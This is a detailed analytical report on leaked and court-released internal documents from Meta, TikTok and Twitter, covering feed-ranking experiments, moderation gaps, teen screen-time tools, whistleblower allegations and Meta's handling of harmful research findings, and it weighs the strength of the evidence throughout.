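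That same month, Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook had not caught everything, but had "made our services inhospitable to those who might do harm". His statement is hard to reconcile with the task force's description of the groups' growth. There is no evidence he had read the report before he testified, though its findings were available inside Facebook. When journalists revealed the report, its authors restricted access to it. Facebook said they had meant it only for their working group.

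The task force wrote that movements like Stop the Steal had "helped incite" the attack. This was the judgement of well-informed staff, who had data on how the groups grew and how much hate they contained, but no estimate of how many group members went to Washington because of what they read on Facebook. After the election, a data scientist noted that posts alleging fraud made up 10% of US views of political content. Political posts were about 7% of what a typical user saw, so posts alleging fraud would be less than 1% of everything in the feed, though surely much more for some users.

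### Vaccine misinformation

Haugen's documents also describe widespread anti-vaccine misinformation. *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021) reports that Facebook's researchers found that subtle changes to how people saw posts in their feeds could easily have reduced it. Facebook replied to the coverage in general terms, saying that it did not "systematically and willfully ignore" inconvenient research.

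Deleting posts has limits as a response to vaccine misinformation. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) examined shared links and suggested that anti-vaccine campaigners may have adapted to Facebook's removals by linking to false material on other sites. Misleading posts about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those they flagged, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Changes to the ranking can reduce the spread of posts that no fact-checker has reviewed, so the researchers' proposal was potentially more useful than faster removal.

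### Countries outside the United States

Facebook expanded into countries where it lacked the staff and software to moderate posts. Its documents describe poor coverage of local languages in Myanmar, Afghanistan, India, Ethiopia and much of the Middle East. The company replied that it had more than 40,000 people working on safety and security, including teams reviewing content in over 70 languages, Michigan Public reported. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the 40,000 includes every safety job in every country, and any one of the 70 languages could still have only a handful of reviewers.

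Sophie Zhang's discoveries illustrate the effects of thin staffing. Between 2018 and 2020 she uncovered networks of political manipulation in 25 countries. Many relied on Facebook Pages, which are meant for organisations. The operators gave the Pages human names and photographs to pass them off as ordinary users. Facebook had a team for fake accounts but none for fake Pages.

In Honduras, the person who managed President Juan Orlando Hernández's Page also controlled several hundred fake ones. Zhang found that 78% of the likes on his posts in June and July 2018 were fake, which made the total about four and a half times the number of real likes. The Guardian reported that Facebook knew about the campaign and let it continue for 11 months.

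In 2019 Zhang found that Azerbaijan's ruling party was using thousands of Pages to harass the opposition. Facebook eventually banned the network, but it returned within months and was still active in June 2021. The Guardian reported that Facebook was planning to remove a set of fake accounts in India until it discovered that a politician from the governing party was involved.

Facebook disputed Zhang's account of its priorities but not her facts. She told the British Parliament that Rosen had said the company would focus its limited staff on Western democracies and on hostile activity from countries such as Russia and Iran. Zhang blamed the delays more on haphazard management than on malice. She said staff ranked problems by their size and press coverage, so a fraud in a small country could go unaddressed for a long time.

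Any company has to set priorities, and protecting large elections first is defensible, but Facebook publicised its successes without mentioning the countries it gave lowest priority. Rosen's 2021 statement lists 16 covert networks that the company removed for targeting the United States. A Honduran voter could reasonably have assumed that Facebook would act as firmly against a network in Honduras. Zhang's evidence shows that Facebook knew about the manipulation and was slow to stop it, but nobody has measured whether the fake likes won Hernández any votes.

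### Experiments during the 2020 election

The best evidence on whether Facebook's feed changes political attitudes comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 election. The study of deactivation and users' mood, described earlier, was part of the same project. The academics again had the final say, but the project's independent observer said Meta had set the agenda. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the early papers.

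*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical design. The researchers recruited 23,377 adults through invitations at the top of the feed. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Facebook showed a randomly chosen group of them fewer posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Participants answered surveys before and after the election, so the researchers could compare this group's attitudes with those of people whose feeds had not changed.

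Other teams tested different changes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports on an experiment that removed political ads for six weeks. The newest paper, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), reports on the removal of posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. The table gives the results for Facebook.

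| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, with no ranking | Over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, almost half as much uncivil content | No significant change in polarisation |
| No reshared posts | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarisation |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 36.2% of views from such sources, against 53.7% in the control group | No measurable change on eight outcomes |
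| No political ads | Ads removed | No detectable change |
| No posts from repeat sources of misinformation | About 70% less content from these sources | No measurable change, even among heavy consumers |

Paying people to leave Facebook or Instagram altogether, as the deactivation study did, also barely changed their political attitudes. The feed was therefore unlikely to be strongly changing the average American's political views over those weeks.

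Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not smaller ones. A change of 0.12 would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a later field experiment, found that five alternative rankings together reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The ranking that added news from a balanced set of sources reduced it by 0.044.

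Exposure to untrustworthy sources also varied widely between users. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content, according to the University of Technology Sydney. For most participants, removing these sources changed only about three posts out of 250 a day. Heavy consumers saw a bigger change in their feeds and still didn't shift their views, though the estimates for them are less precise.

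### Emergency measures during the feed experiment

Another problem with the experiment that put the newest posts first is that it compared this chronological feed with a Facebook ranking that wasn't normal at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had introduced its 63 emergency changes during the experiment, which the published paper did not report. Using separate Meta data on news links, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets had fallen by about 24%.

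This could substantially change one of the main findings. The original researchers reported that the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or about 59 views for every 100. If the emergency measures had cut those views by 24% for the whole period, the ranked feed would otherwise have had about 78 (59 divided by 0.76). The normal ranking would then have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22%, roughly half the published figure.

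That correction is rough because the emergency measures covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The original researchers stand by their results and say they had urged more caution than Meta showed when it cited them. But Facebook knew when it had changed the ranking, and readers of the paper needed that information.

The criticism is less of a problem for the finding about attitudes. If the emergency measures widened the usual gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, the experiment had a better chance of detecting an effect on people's views, and it still found none. But it can't show how the ordinary ranking affected users in 2018 or 2019, before Facebook had fixed some of the problems its researchers identified.

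### Effects on politicians and publishers

All of these experiments compared individuals living through the same election. But Facebook's researchers had warned that the ranking encouraged politicians and publishers to produce angrier material. If a party writes nastier posts because they spread further, people in both groups of an experiment will see them or hear about them on television, so comparing the groups can't detect that effect.

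Evidence about whole societies is much weaker. About 14 months after the 2018 change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns were prominent on Facebook and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab, which reported the data, acknowledged that such articles might have risen regardless of the ranking. In Spain, insults and threats on political Facebook pages increased by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the dispute could explain the increase. Zuckerberg argued that polarisation had grown in the United States while staying flat or falling in many countries where people use social media just as heavily. This counts against the idea that Facebook divides every society, but the ranking could still have made existing American divisions worse.

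A better test would change the ranking for whole countries and compare what their politicians post afterwards. By April 2020 Facebook had reduced the boost for reshared posts in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, so it may have some of the data this comparison would need.

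## Disclosures from TikTok and Twitter

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from Meta and can't show how other companies behaved, but internal material has also emerged from TikTok and Twitter. TikTok promoted a time limit for teenagers after its own test found that the limit made almost no difference, which closely resembles what happened at Meta. The evidence on Twitter is harder to judge because it consists of a former executive's allegations, most of them still unresolved, and files that a new owner gave to journalists he chose.

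### How TikTok's documents became public

In October 2024, thirteen states and Washington, D.C. sued TikTok after an investigation lasting more than two years. Their complaints quoted internal documents, but the quotations were redacted at TikTok's request, according to Connecticut Public (2024). The redactions in Kentucky's complaint were faulty, and reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read about 30 pages of hidden text by copying it and pasting it elsewhere. After the station published extracts, a judge sealed the whole complaint at the request of Kentucky's attorney general.

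In *States probed TikTok for years*, Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported for NPR on all the redacted passages in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok. Most were summaries of TikTok's studies and messages, written by Kentucky's lawyers. Readers can rarely check these summaries against a study's sample size, as they often can with the slide headlines in Haugen's documents, so it matters which words are TikTok's and which are the state's.

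The most repeated claim from the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) is that TikTok can addict someone in 35 minutes. An internal document apparently said that a user forms a habit after 260 videos. The *Complaint* adds that videos can be as short as eight seconds and concludes that an average user is likely to become addicted "in under 35 minutes", which is 260 times eight seconds. If the videos averaged 30 seconds, watching 260 of them would take over two hours. The 35-minute figure and the word "addicted" both come from the state, and a habit of opening an app is much milder than an addiction.

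### The 60-minute limit

TikTok gave teenagers a default daily limit of 60 minutes, which parents could set anywhere from 40 minutes to two hours. The reporter Sylvia Goodman told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the default was a prompt, though TikTok publicly called it a limit. When TikTok tested the prompts, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4%.

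TikTok judged the tool by three measures, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. An executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the tool only on condition that its effect on the company's "core metrics" was minimal, according to the Manila Bulletin's copy of the same report (2024).

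A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." One employee's message is weak evidence of company policy on its own, but this one is consistent with the list of measures and Zhu's condition. TikTok also showed users videos urging them to take a break, similar to Instagram's "Take a Break" reminders. An executive called the videos "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

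TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". Some of the material was old, since several of the dated documents come from 2019 to 2021. But in the same statement Haurek listed "default screentime limits" among the company's "robust safeguards", so TikTok was still relying on the tool in October 2024. TikTok could have supplied the missing context by publishing the rest of the experiment. The full results might have shown, for example, that a few heavy users benefited more than the average user.

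Without such evidence, the public description was misleading. A parent who hears of a 60-minute limit will expect it to noticeably affect a child who uses the app for nearly two hours a day. Instagram was more candid in 2021, when Adam Mosseri told reporters that hiding like counts had done less than expected.

### Compulsive use and harmful videos

TikTok's staff also wrote in one document that young adults can control their screen time but that minors lack the "executive function" to do so. Another document said that compulsive use "correlates with a slew of negative mental effects", including anxiety and loss of memory formation, and that it interferes with sleep, schoolwork and time with family. The second document describes only a correlation, so it is weak evidence that the app caused these problems. The first is more damaging for TikTok because the company was offering teenagers time-management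 tools that depended on self-control, which its own staff thought teenagers lacked.

Employees set up test accounts to see how quickly the app would start to recommend distressing videos. One employee followed several accounts that posted about pain and sadness, and reported that it took 20 minutes to "drop into 'negative' filter bubble", meaning a feed dominated by such material. Because the employee sought out this material, the test doesn't measure how often this happens to ordinary users, but it does show what a teenager who already feels low could see within half an hour.

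Software checked TikTok videos first, and people reviewed only those that had drawn enough views. Some self-harm videos passed 75,000 views before TikTok removed them. When a child went to hospital after attempting a dangerous challenge, staff had a prepared press statement that "we do not allow content that depicts, promotes, normalizes, or glorifies" such behaviour. Yet according to internal policy documents, TikTok "allows" some videos of dangerous driving, drug use and disordered eating that its public guidelines mostly prohibit. It often left these videos up but stopped recommending them.

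TikTok also estimated its "leakage", the share of rule-breaking content that it failed to remove. Facebook's proactive rate does not measure this. The last column of the table, calculated from the published percentages, gives the smallest sample that could have produced each one.

| Rule-breaking content | Leakage rate | Smallest sample that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fetishising minors | 100% | 1 of 1 |
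| Glorifying sexual assault of minors | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Physical abuse of minors | 39.13% | 9 of 23 |
| Normalising paedophilia | 35.71% | 5 of 14 |
| Sexual solicitation involving minors | 33.33% | 1 of 3 |
| Leading minors off the platform | 30.36% | 17 of 56 |

Larger samples could give the same percentages, so the calculation doesn't show how many videos TikTok checked. But it is a good reason not to cite "100%" as evidence that TikTok never caught such videos. Even on the most cautious reading, staff knew that moderation was missing some of the worst material on the app.

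Haurek also cited "proactively removing suspected underage users" as a safeguard. According to the complaint, moderators had instructions not to act on a report that a user was under 13 unless the account itself identified them as under 13. Few children who lied about their age to get an account are likely to say so on their profile. Both statements could be true if TikTok found underage users by other means, but parents and teachers who reported a child would have expected moderators to do more.

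More TikTok documents have since come out through the courts. Legal Newsline's *Internal documents reveal TikTok's awareness of addictive nature and ineffective safety tools* reported that Nebraska's attorney general had officially released extracts describing "many coercive design tactics". Kentucky's complaint also contains the phrase "coercive design tactics", which suggests that both states drew on the same documents. This makes it less likely that Kentucky misquoted them, but it adds little new evidence. *TikTok employees were candid internally about platform harms, US court documents show* (Hughes, 2026) reports that filings in a California federal court show employees worrying, years before the lawsuits, about the number of children under 13 on the app.

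### Where the states' cases stand

No jury has yet decided whether TikTok deceived anyone. Alabama's case was due to be the first to reach a jury, in Montgomery on September 28, 2026, and was expected to give a rare look inside the company. ChinaTechNews' *First US trial against TikTok to test claims* (2026) reports that at least 27 other states and Washington, D.C. had sued by then. TikTok settled with Alabama three days before the trial. Scientific American noted that it had also settled, on undisclosed terms, before the Los Angeles trial that ended in a verdict against Meta and YouTube.

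Under the Alabama agreement, TikTok must give teenagers in the state a two-hour daily limit, block their use from midnight to 6 a.m. and prompt them to pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. Teenagers in TikTok's own test averaged 107 minutes, so the two-hour limit will affect only the heavier users, and the overnight block could matter more.

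Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, considers TikTok's commitments weak compared with Meta's and reports that Alabama receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Jones (2026), in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*, reports that 40 must do so within a set period. Alabama therefore has a financial interest in other states settling. Each settlement before trial also removes an occasion when TikTok's executives would have to explain the documents under oath.

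Several of the remaining cases can go ahead. In Kentucky, the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) rejected TikTok's argument that the suit was barred by free-speech law and Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The judge reasoned that the state was challenging TikTok's own design and statements about safety tools. She had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, and TikTok denies liability. Courts in Virginia and Minnesota also refused to dismiss similar suits, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward* and the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026).

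The federal government had sued separately over the data of children under 13. TikTok settled that case for $400 million in August 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026).

### Zatko's complaint against Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who ran security at Twitter until January 2022, made allegations about the company's protection of users' data and its honesty with regulators and investors.

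In 2011 Twitter settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had mishandled private information and let too many employees control the service. Twitter promised to maintain "a comprehensive information security program". Zatko alleged that it had never fully complied and had misled regulators about its progress. According to Michigan Public (2022), he said the company did not properly restrict staff access to its core software, failed to delete closed accounts promptly and ran laptops and servers without up-to-date security software. He also warned that these weaknesses exposed Twitter to foreign spies.

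Zatko's allegation about fake accounts drew the most attention because Elon Musk was then trying to abandon his $44 billion purchase of Twitter, arguing that the company had understated how many it had. Twitter had told investors that fake accounts made up less than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", the people it could show ads to. Columbia Journalism Review quoted a commentator who thought Zatko accepted that figure and was complaining that Twitter disclosed nothing about the fake accounts it had already excluded from the count.

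Suppose 100 accounts are active on a given day. Twitter identifies 15 as spam and excludes them, but misses four fakes among the other 85. It would publish a figure of 4/85, or 4.7%, although 19% of the active accounts are fake. An advertiser mainly needs the first number, but someone trying to gauge how many accounts in an online argument are real needs the second. As with Facebook's proactive rate, the published figure could be accurate and still mislead most people. Zatko added that executives earned bonuses for increasing the number of users but none for finding fake ones, which encouraged "deliberate ignorance".

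Twitter called the complaint "a false narrative" that was "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies", and said its "opportunistic timing" seemed designed to harm the company, ASIS International reported. Twitter had fired Zatko, and his complaint came when it could do the company the most damage. Those are reasons to check his claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false, and few people were better placed to know how many employees could access users' data.

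### What became of the allegations

Whistleblower Aid confirmed that the redacted complaint posted online was authentic, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. That establishes only what Zatko alleged. Two other events from 2022 lend his account some support, though neither confirms it:

- In August, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of charges related to spying on users for Saudi Arabia. The case proved that a foreign government could exploit an employee's access, but the spying took place years before Zatko joined the company.
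- In May, Twitter paid $150 million in a new settlement with the FTC. That case was about using phone numbers and email addresses for advertising after people had supplied them for security. It shows that Twitter had misled users about their data, but not that its servers were as badly protected as Zatko said.

No court ruled on the dispute over fake accounts, because Musk completed the purchase in October 2022. Zatko's most serious claim, that Twitter had deceived the FTC about its security, also appears to be undecided. The agencies that received his complaint could demand the logs and internal reports needed to test it, but the public could not. His allegation of direct deception is credible, but it has much less public evidence behind it than the cases against Meta or TikTok.

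### The Twitter Files

Weeks after buying Twitter, Musk began giving internal emails, chat messages and screenshots to a small group of writers, including Matt Taibbi, Bari Weiss and Michael Shellenberger. He had promised evidence of "free speech suppression" under the previous management. The writers published the material as threads on Twitter between December 2022 and March 2023.

The first thread dealt with Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block a New York Post story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. Staff had argued over whether the story fell under the company's ban on hacked material. Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, reversed the decision within days and called it a mistake. Musk said Twitter had acted "under orders from the government". Taibbi wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the story. In June 2023, Twitter's own lawyers, by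 then working for Musk, denied in court that the files showed government coercion.

Other threads revealed that Twitter had reduced how many people saw some accounts by labelling them "Search Blacklist" or "Do Not Amplify". The company had long denied "shadow banning", which it defined as making posts invisible to everyone except their author. The denial was true under that definition but misleading to users who understood the term more broadly. Moderators also could not act against some prominent conservative accounts without consulting senior staff, an arrangement much like Facebook's cross-check. Twitter had also knowingly left up accounts that the US military used for a covert influence campaign in the Middle East, in some cases for years.

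The files were much weaker evidence that Twitter's moderation was politically biased. Weiss showed labels on several conservative accounts but did not say how many accounts had labels in total or what their politics were. Her examples would look the same if Twitter had restricted left-wing accounts just as often. Taibbi published a request from Joe Biden's campaign to review five tweets, along with a staff member's reply, "Handled these." He did not say what the tweets contained. At least four contained nude images of Hunter Biden, which broke Twitter's rules regardless of who reported them. Former employees said that Republican officials had also sent requests, so many that Twitter kept a database of them.

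Haugen and the state lawyers also selected their documents, but they were accusing a company that held the complete record and could publish more of it in reply. Musk, by contrast, owned the record behind the Twitter Files, and the former executives he accused had lost access to messages that might have explained their decisions. He could also withhold anything about his own conduct, since the files covered decisions made before he took over. Taibbi said he had agreed to conditions that he did not disclose, while Weiss said her only condition was to publish first on Twitter.

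The findings that weaken Musk's case are therefore the most reliable, because he had no reason to want them published. Taibbi's statement about the laptop story is the clearest example. Dorsey urged Musk to "make everything public now", though a full release would also have exposed users' private messages and personal details. Musk could have tested his accusation of bias more safely by having his staff count every account with a restrictive label. Outside researchers could then have checked a random sample to see each account's politics and why Twitter had restricted it.

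## Meta research that was stopped, narrowed or sent through lawyers

The findings discussed so far came to light because someone had written them down. A company can avoid having such a record by ending a study early, cutting awkward questions or deleting the answers. Since 2025, whistleblowers and courts have released a lot of evidence that Meta did this, but its quality varies. Virtual reality researchers have given detailed, first-hand accounts of lawyers narrowing their studies. Project Mercury, a cancelled study of what happens when people quit Facebook, is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Notes about discrediting Jonathan Haidt record a plan that Meta may never have carried out.

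### Project Mercury

Meta began Project Mercury in late 2019 to learn how its platforms affected people's emotional well-being, social behaviour and exposure to information, according to Firstpost. It worked with Nielsen, a survey and measurement company. People who gave up Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

Lawyers for American school districts made the result public in a November 2025 court filing, which Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes. The filing alleges that Meta stopped further work and published nothing. Internally, the company attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. One researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another feared that Meta would look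 like the tobacco companies, "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In posts that LegalReader quoted, he called it a pilot for more complex research and said staff had designed it to overcome expectation effects. He said it failed to do so and found only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

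Expectation effects are a problem for this kind of study. Patients in a drug trial don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, but people who give up Facebook know they have done so. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better after a week away even if nothing has changed. However, the pattern Stone described has another explanation. If Facebook does make some people unhappy, they are more likely than others to believe that it is bad for them, and they would also improve the most after leaving it.

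Stone was right that the result resembled published research. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reported a randomised experiment, run before the 2018 US midterm elections, in which four weeks without Facebook improved people's subjective well-being. A first version came out in January 2019, months before Mercury began. The effect was therefore already public, though confirmation from Meta would have carried weight with lawmakers.

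Meta also kept using the method. In autumn 2020 it helped academics run the much larger deactivation experiment described earlier. As in Mercury, participants knew that they had left the platform. The published results showed a small improvement in mood. Their publication is evidence against the idea that Meta was determined to suppress any such finding, but Meta's support for a study with the same limitation makes it harder for the company to argue that Mercury's design was worthless.

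The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury doesn't directly contradict this, because it tested a break from Facebook and the reported account doesn't show that its participants were teenagers. But Meta had piloted a method it might have adapted for older teenagers, and it had surveyed tens of thousands of teenagers about Instagram. An accurate answer would have mentioned this work and the company's doubts about it. If the filing describes the exchange correctly, the omission was serious.

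Nearly all of this comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The underlying documents were not public in November 2025, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. The Insurance Journal report doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement, so readers can't judge whether the result was strong enough to justify a bigger study.

### What the virtual reality researchers told Congress

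In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Both had worked in Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets.

Sattizahn, a neuroscientist, was at Meta from 2018 to 2024. He says that after Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021, the company assigned lawyers to researchers who worked on sensitive subjects such as safety and young people. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, alleges that Meta then controlled their research at every stage:

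- Before a study, it decided which topics, questions and methods they could use.
- During a study, it could order them to stop.
- Afterwards, it softened or removed findings in their reports and restricted who could read them.
- In some cases it had recordings and notes destroyed, or made outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could say it didn't know about them.

In one of his surveys, 44% of VR users said they had experienced harm in the past three weeks. That figure includes rudeness, which 39% reported, so it isn't a measure of serious harm. Verbal sexual advances were more common among women, with 23% reporting them, compared with 9% of men. Harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men.

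After these results, Sattizahn says, a Meta lawyer told him to remove every question about emotional or psychological well-being from the survey. He objected that this would make it harder to prevent the harm, and in his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he recalls the lawyer replying, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." He also says Meta told him to describe the problems as industry-wide, although his data came from users of Meta's headsets.

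Meta resumed headset sales in Germany in 2022. Researchers there interviewed a mother whose elder son described how his younger brother used VR. Sattizahn alleges that the research found strangers had demanded sex acts and nude photographs from underage children, and that Meta ordered him to erase the evidence.

Savage was the only researcher on her team who specialised in young people's use of VR. In mid-2022 Meta opened Horizon, its main social VR app, to teenagers, and it later lowered the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10. Meta assigned Savage to research the lower age limit, but she says the company's lawyers never let her study anyone under 13. She instead searched public app reviews for accounts of children who had been harmed. Meta's managers also approved and then dropped Project Horton, her proposed study of how to establish users' ages.

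Sattizahn says a research director told him that with better age data, Meta would probably have to remove a large number of accounts. An internal document described the lower age limit as an "alternative" response to pressure from the Federal Trade Commission to find and remove underage users. Allowing 10-year-olds would leave the company with fewer underage users to find. Arturo Béjar similarly told jurors at a trial in August 2026 that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 on its platforms, Fortune (2026) reported.

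### Meta's denial

A Meta spokesperson told Fox News that the claims were "nonsense" and rested on documents chosen to create a false narrative. The company had already answered many of the claims in The Washington Post, which first reported the disclosure. Savage (2025) goes through those answers one by one in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. The table lists the main allegations alongside Meta's answers.

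| What the researchers allege | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Lawyers rejected studies, cut questions and edited reports. | Lawyers advise, research leaders decide, and lawyers never edit results. |
| Meta ordered the deletion of evidence about children in Germany. | Any deletion would have been to comply with privacy law. |
| Lawyers barred Savage from studying children under 13. | There was no blanket ban, and Meta has approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on subjects including youth safety and well-being since 2022. |
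| Meta dropped Project Horton after approving it. | Meta was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. |

The figure of nearly 180 studies is consistent with the main complaint, because the researchers never claimed that Meta had banned all safety research. Sattizahn says they did many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they describe. The figure is also a count of approvals, so it could include projects like Horton that never went ahead.

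Meta's privacy argument is stronger than the researchers allow. The researchers say American and European privacy rules didn't apply because they had interviewed the mother, with her consent, and collected nothing that would identify the child. But European law covers information about any identifiable person, whoever supplies it, and a recording of a mother and brother discussing a boy could easily identify him. That might justify deleting the recording, but it wouldn't obviously justify deleting an anonymous note that a child had received sexual demands, which Meta needed to make its headsets safer.

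Meta and the researchers contradict each other about the lawyers' role. Sattizahn says that, with rare exceptions, lawyers reviewed every report he published after the 2021 leak and edited its results. Savage says the same happened to her and to colleagues on other products. Meta could test these claims by comparing earlier and later drafts of the reports and publishing what changed. Until it does, the sworn and broadly consistent accounts of several researchers are more convincing than a spokesperson's general denial, though the researchers chose which documents to hand over.

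Savage's evidence about Horton is also persuasive. She says the parental controls that Meta gave as a reason for dropping the study were already public when the company approved it. Asking for a birth date doesn't solve the problem either, because a child can enter a false one.

### Attorney-client privilege

Companies have good reasons to involve lawyers in research on children, which raises legal questions such as consent and data protection. But involving a lawyer can also affect what a court later sees, because American attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The privilege exists so that people can speak frankly to their lawyers.

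Privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts. A survey result doesn't become secret because a researcher emails it to a lawyer. Three examples show how the rule would usually apply to research:

- A researcher asks a company lawyer whether she may record an interview with a 12-year-old. The exchange is privileged, because she is asking for legal advice.
- A researcher sends survey results to a colleague and copies in a lawyer. The message is probably not privileged, because the lawyer's name on it doesn't make it a request for advice.
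- A lawyer tells a researcher to drop a question because the answer could expose the company to lawsuits. This probably is legal advice, so the company can usually withhold it, although it would be excellent evidence that the company was avoiding knowledge.

The third kind of message can lose its privilege under the crime-fraud exception, which applies if the client used the lawyer's advice to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. The side asking for the documents doesn't have to prove the crime or fraud at that stage, but it must give the judge good reason to suspect one and to think that the advice helped the client commit or conceal it. The exception can apply even if the lawyer knew nothing about it.

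In October 2026, plaintiffs in the federal litigation over young people's use of social media filed previously redacted Meta documents. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, studies industry influence on research. O'Connor (2026) writes in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* that Meta copied lawyers into risky correspondence so that it could claim privilege, and that the judge rejected the claim.

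Her account doesn't give the judge's grounds, which matter because a ruling under the crime-fraud exception would be much worse for Meta than a finding that the messages weren't really requests for legal advice. The second would imply nothing about fraud, and companies in large lawsuits often claim privilege too broadly. An article on After Babel, a site that publishes Haidt's work, accuses Meta's lawyers of helping to hide evidence as tobacco lawyers once did, but losing a dispute over privilege would not be enough to prove that.

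### Blocked studies and the National Academies

The October documents support part of what the VR researchers had said a year earlier. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta rebuffed its own staff's efforts to study how social media affected teenagers' health. According to O'Connor, researchers were frustrated that lawyers kept stopping such studies. One researcher asked whether "legal" would approve a study if it "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes".

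The researcher's question suggests that staff thought the lawyers objected to the possible answers. If the worry had been children's privacy, asking about good experiences would have raised it too. But the researcher asked in frustration, and the lawyers may have had other objections. Their reply would be better evidence of their reasons than a colleague's suspicion.

In other documents, Meta staff discussed proposing that the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the US government on science, review social media and young people's mental health. Staff wanted Meta to "get credit" for the idea and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". If the company couldn't influence the Academies enough, it could work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded".

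Excluding product features would have mattered even if the review was entirely accurate. A review of social media in general might find that the average effect on teenagers was small or uncertain, but it could not show whether Instagram should change what it recommends to girls who feel bad about their bodies. These documents show what Meta's staff wanted, but not whether the Academies accepted any of it.

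### The plan to discredit Jonathan Haidt

On March 7 and 8, 2023, Meta employees met to discuss Haidt, who had recently published an online essay on research into teenagers' mental health. His best-selling book *The Anxious Generation*, which helped build support for banning children from social media, came out the following year. Minutes of the meetings are titled "Well-being Meeting Sound-check Notes". Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026) reproduces much of The Guardian's report on them.

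In the minutes, "Curtiss" (apparently Curtiss Cobb, then a vice-president of research) has the goal of getting "the academic community to disavow Haidt" so that the media would no longer find him credible. The note continues, "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them", and describes the plan as a "below-the-line campaign". Elsewhere, the minutes mention a "whisper strategy" to turn other academics against Haidt.

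The minutes describe getting academics to attack Haidt without revealing Meta's part in it, so that readers would take the criticism for independent opinion. That would have been deceptive even if every criticism was correct. Meta was entitled to argue that Haidt had misread the evidence, as plenty of independent researchers think he has, and it could have published a rebuttal under its own name, with its data attached.

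The Guardian could not establish whether Meta acted on any of this. Auerbach (2026), in *Meta’s Jonathan Haidt ‘smear campaign’ is Big Tech overreach*, points out that the people in the meeting belonged to a research team and were not the company's top executives. Minutes also compress what people say, so a reader can't tell a settled plan from someone thinking aloud. But Cobb was senior enough to put the idea into practice, and the entry calls it his "goal for this work".

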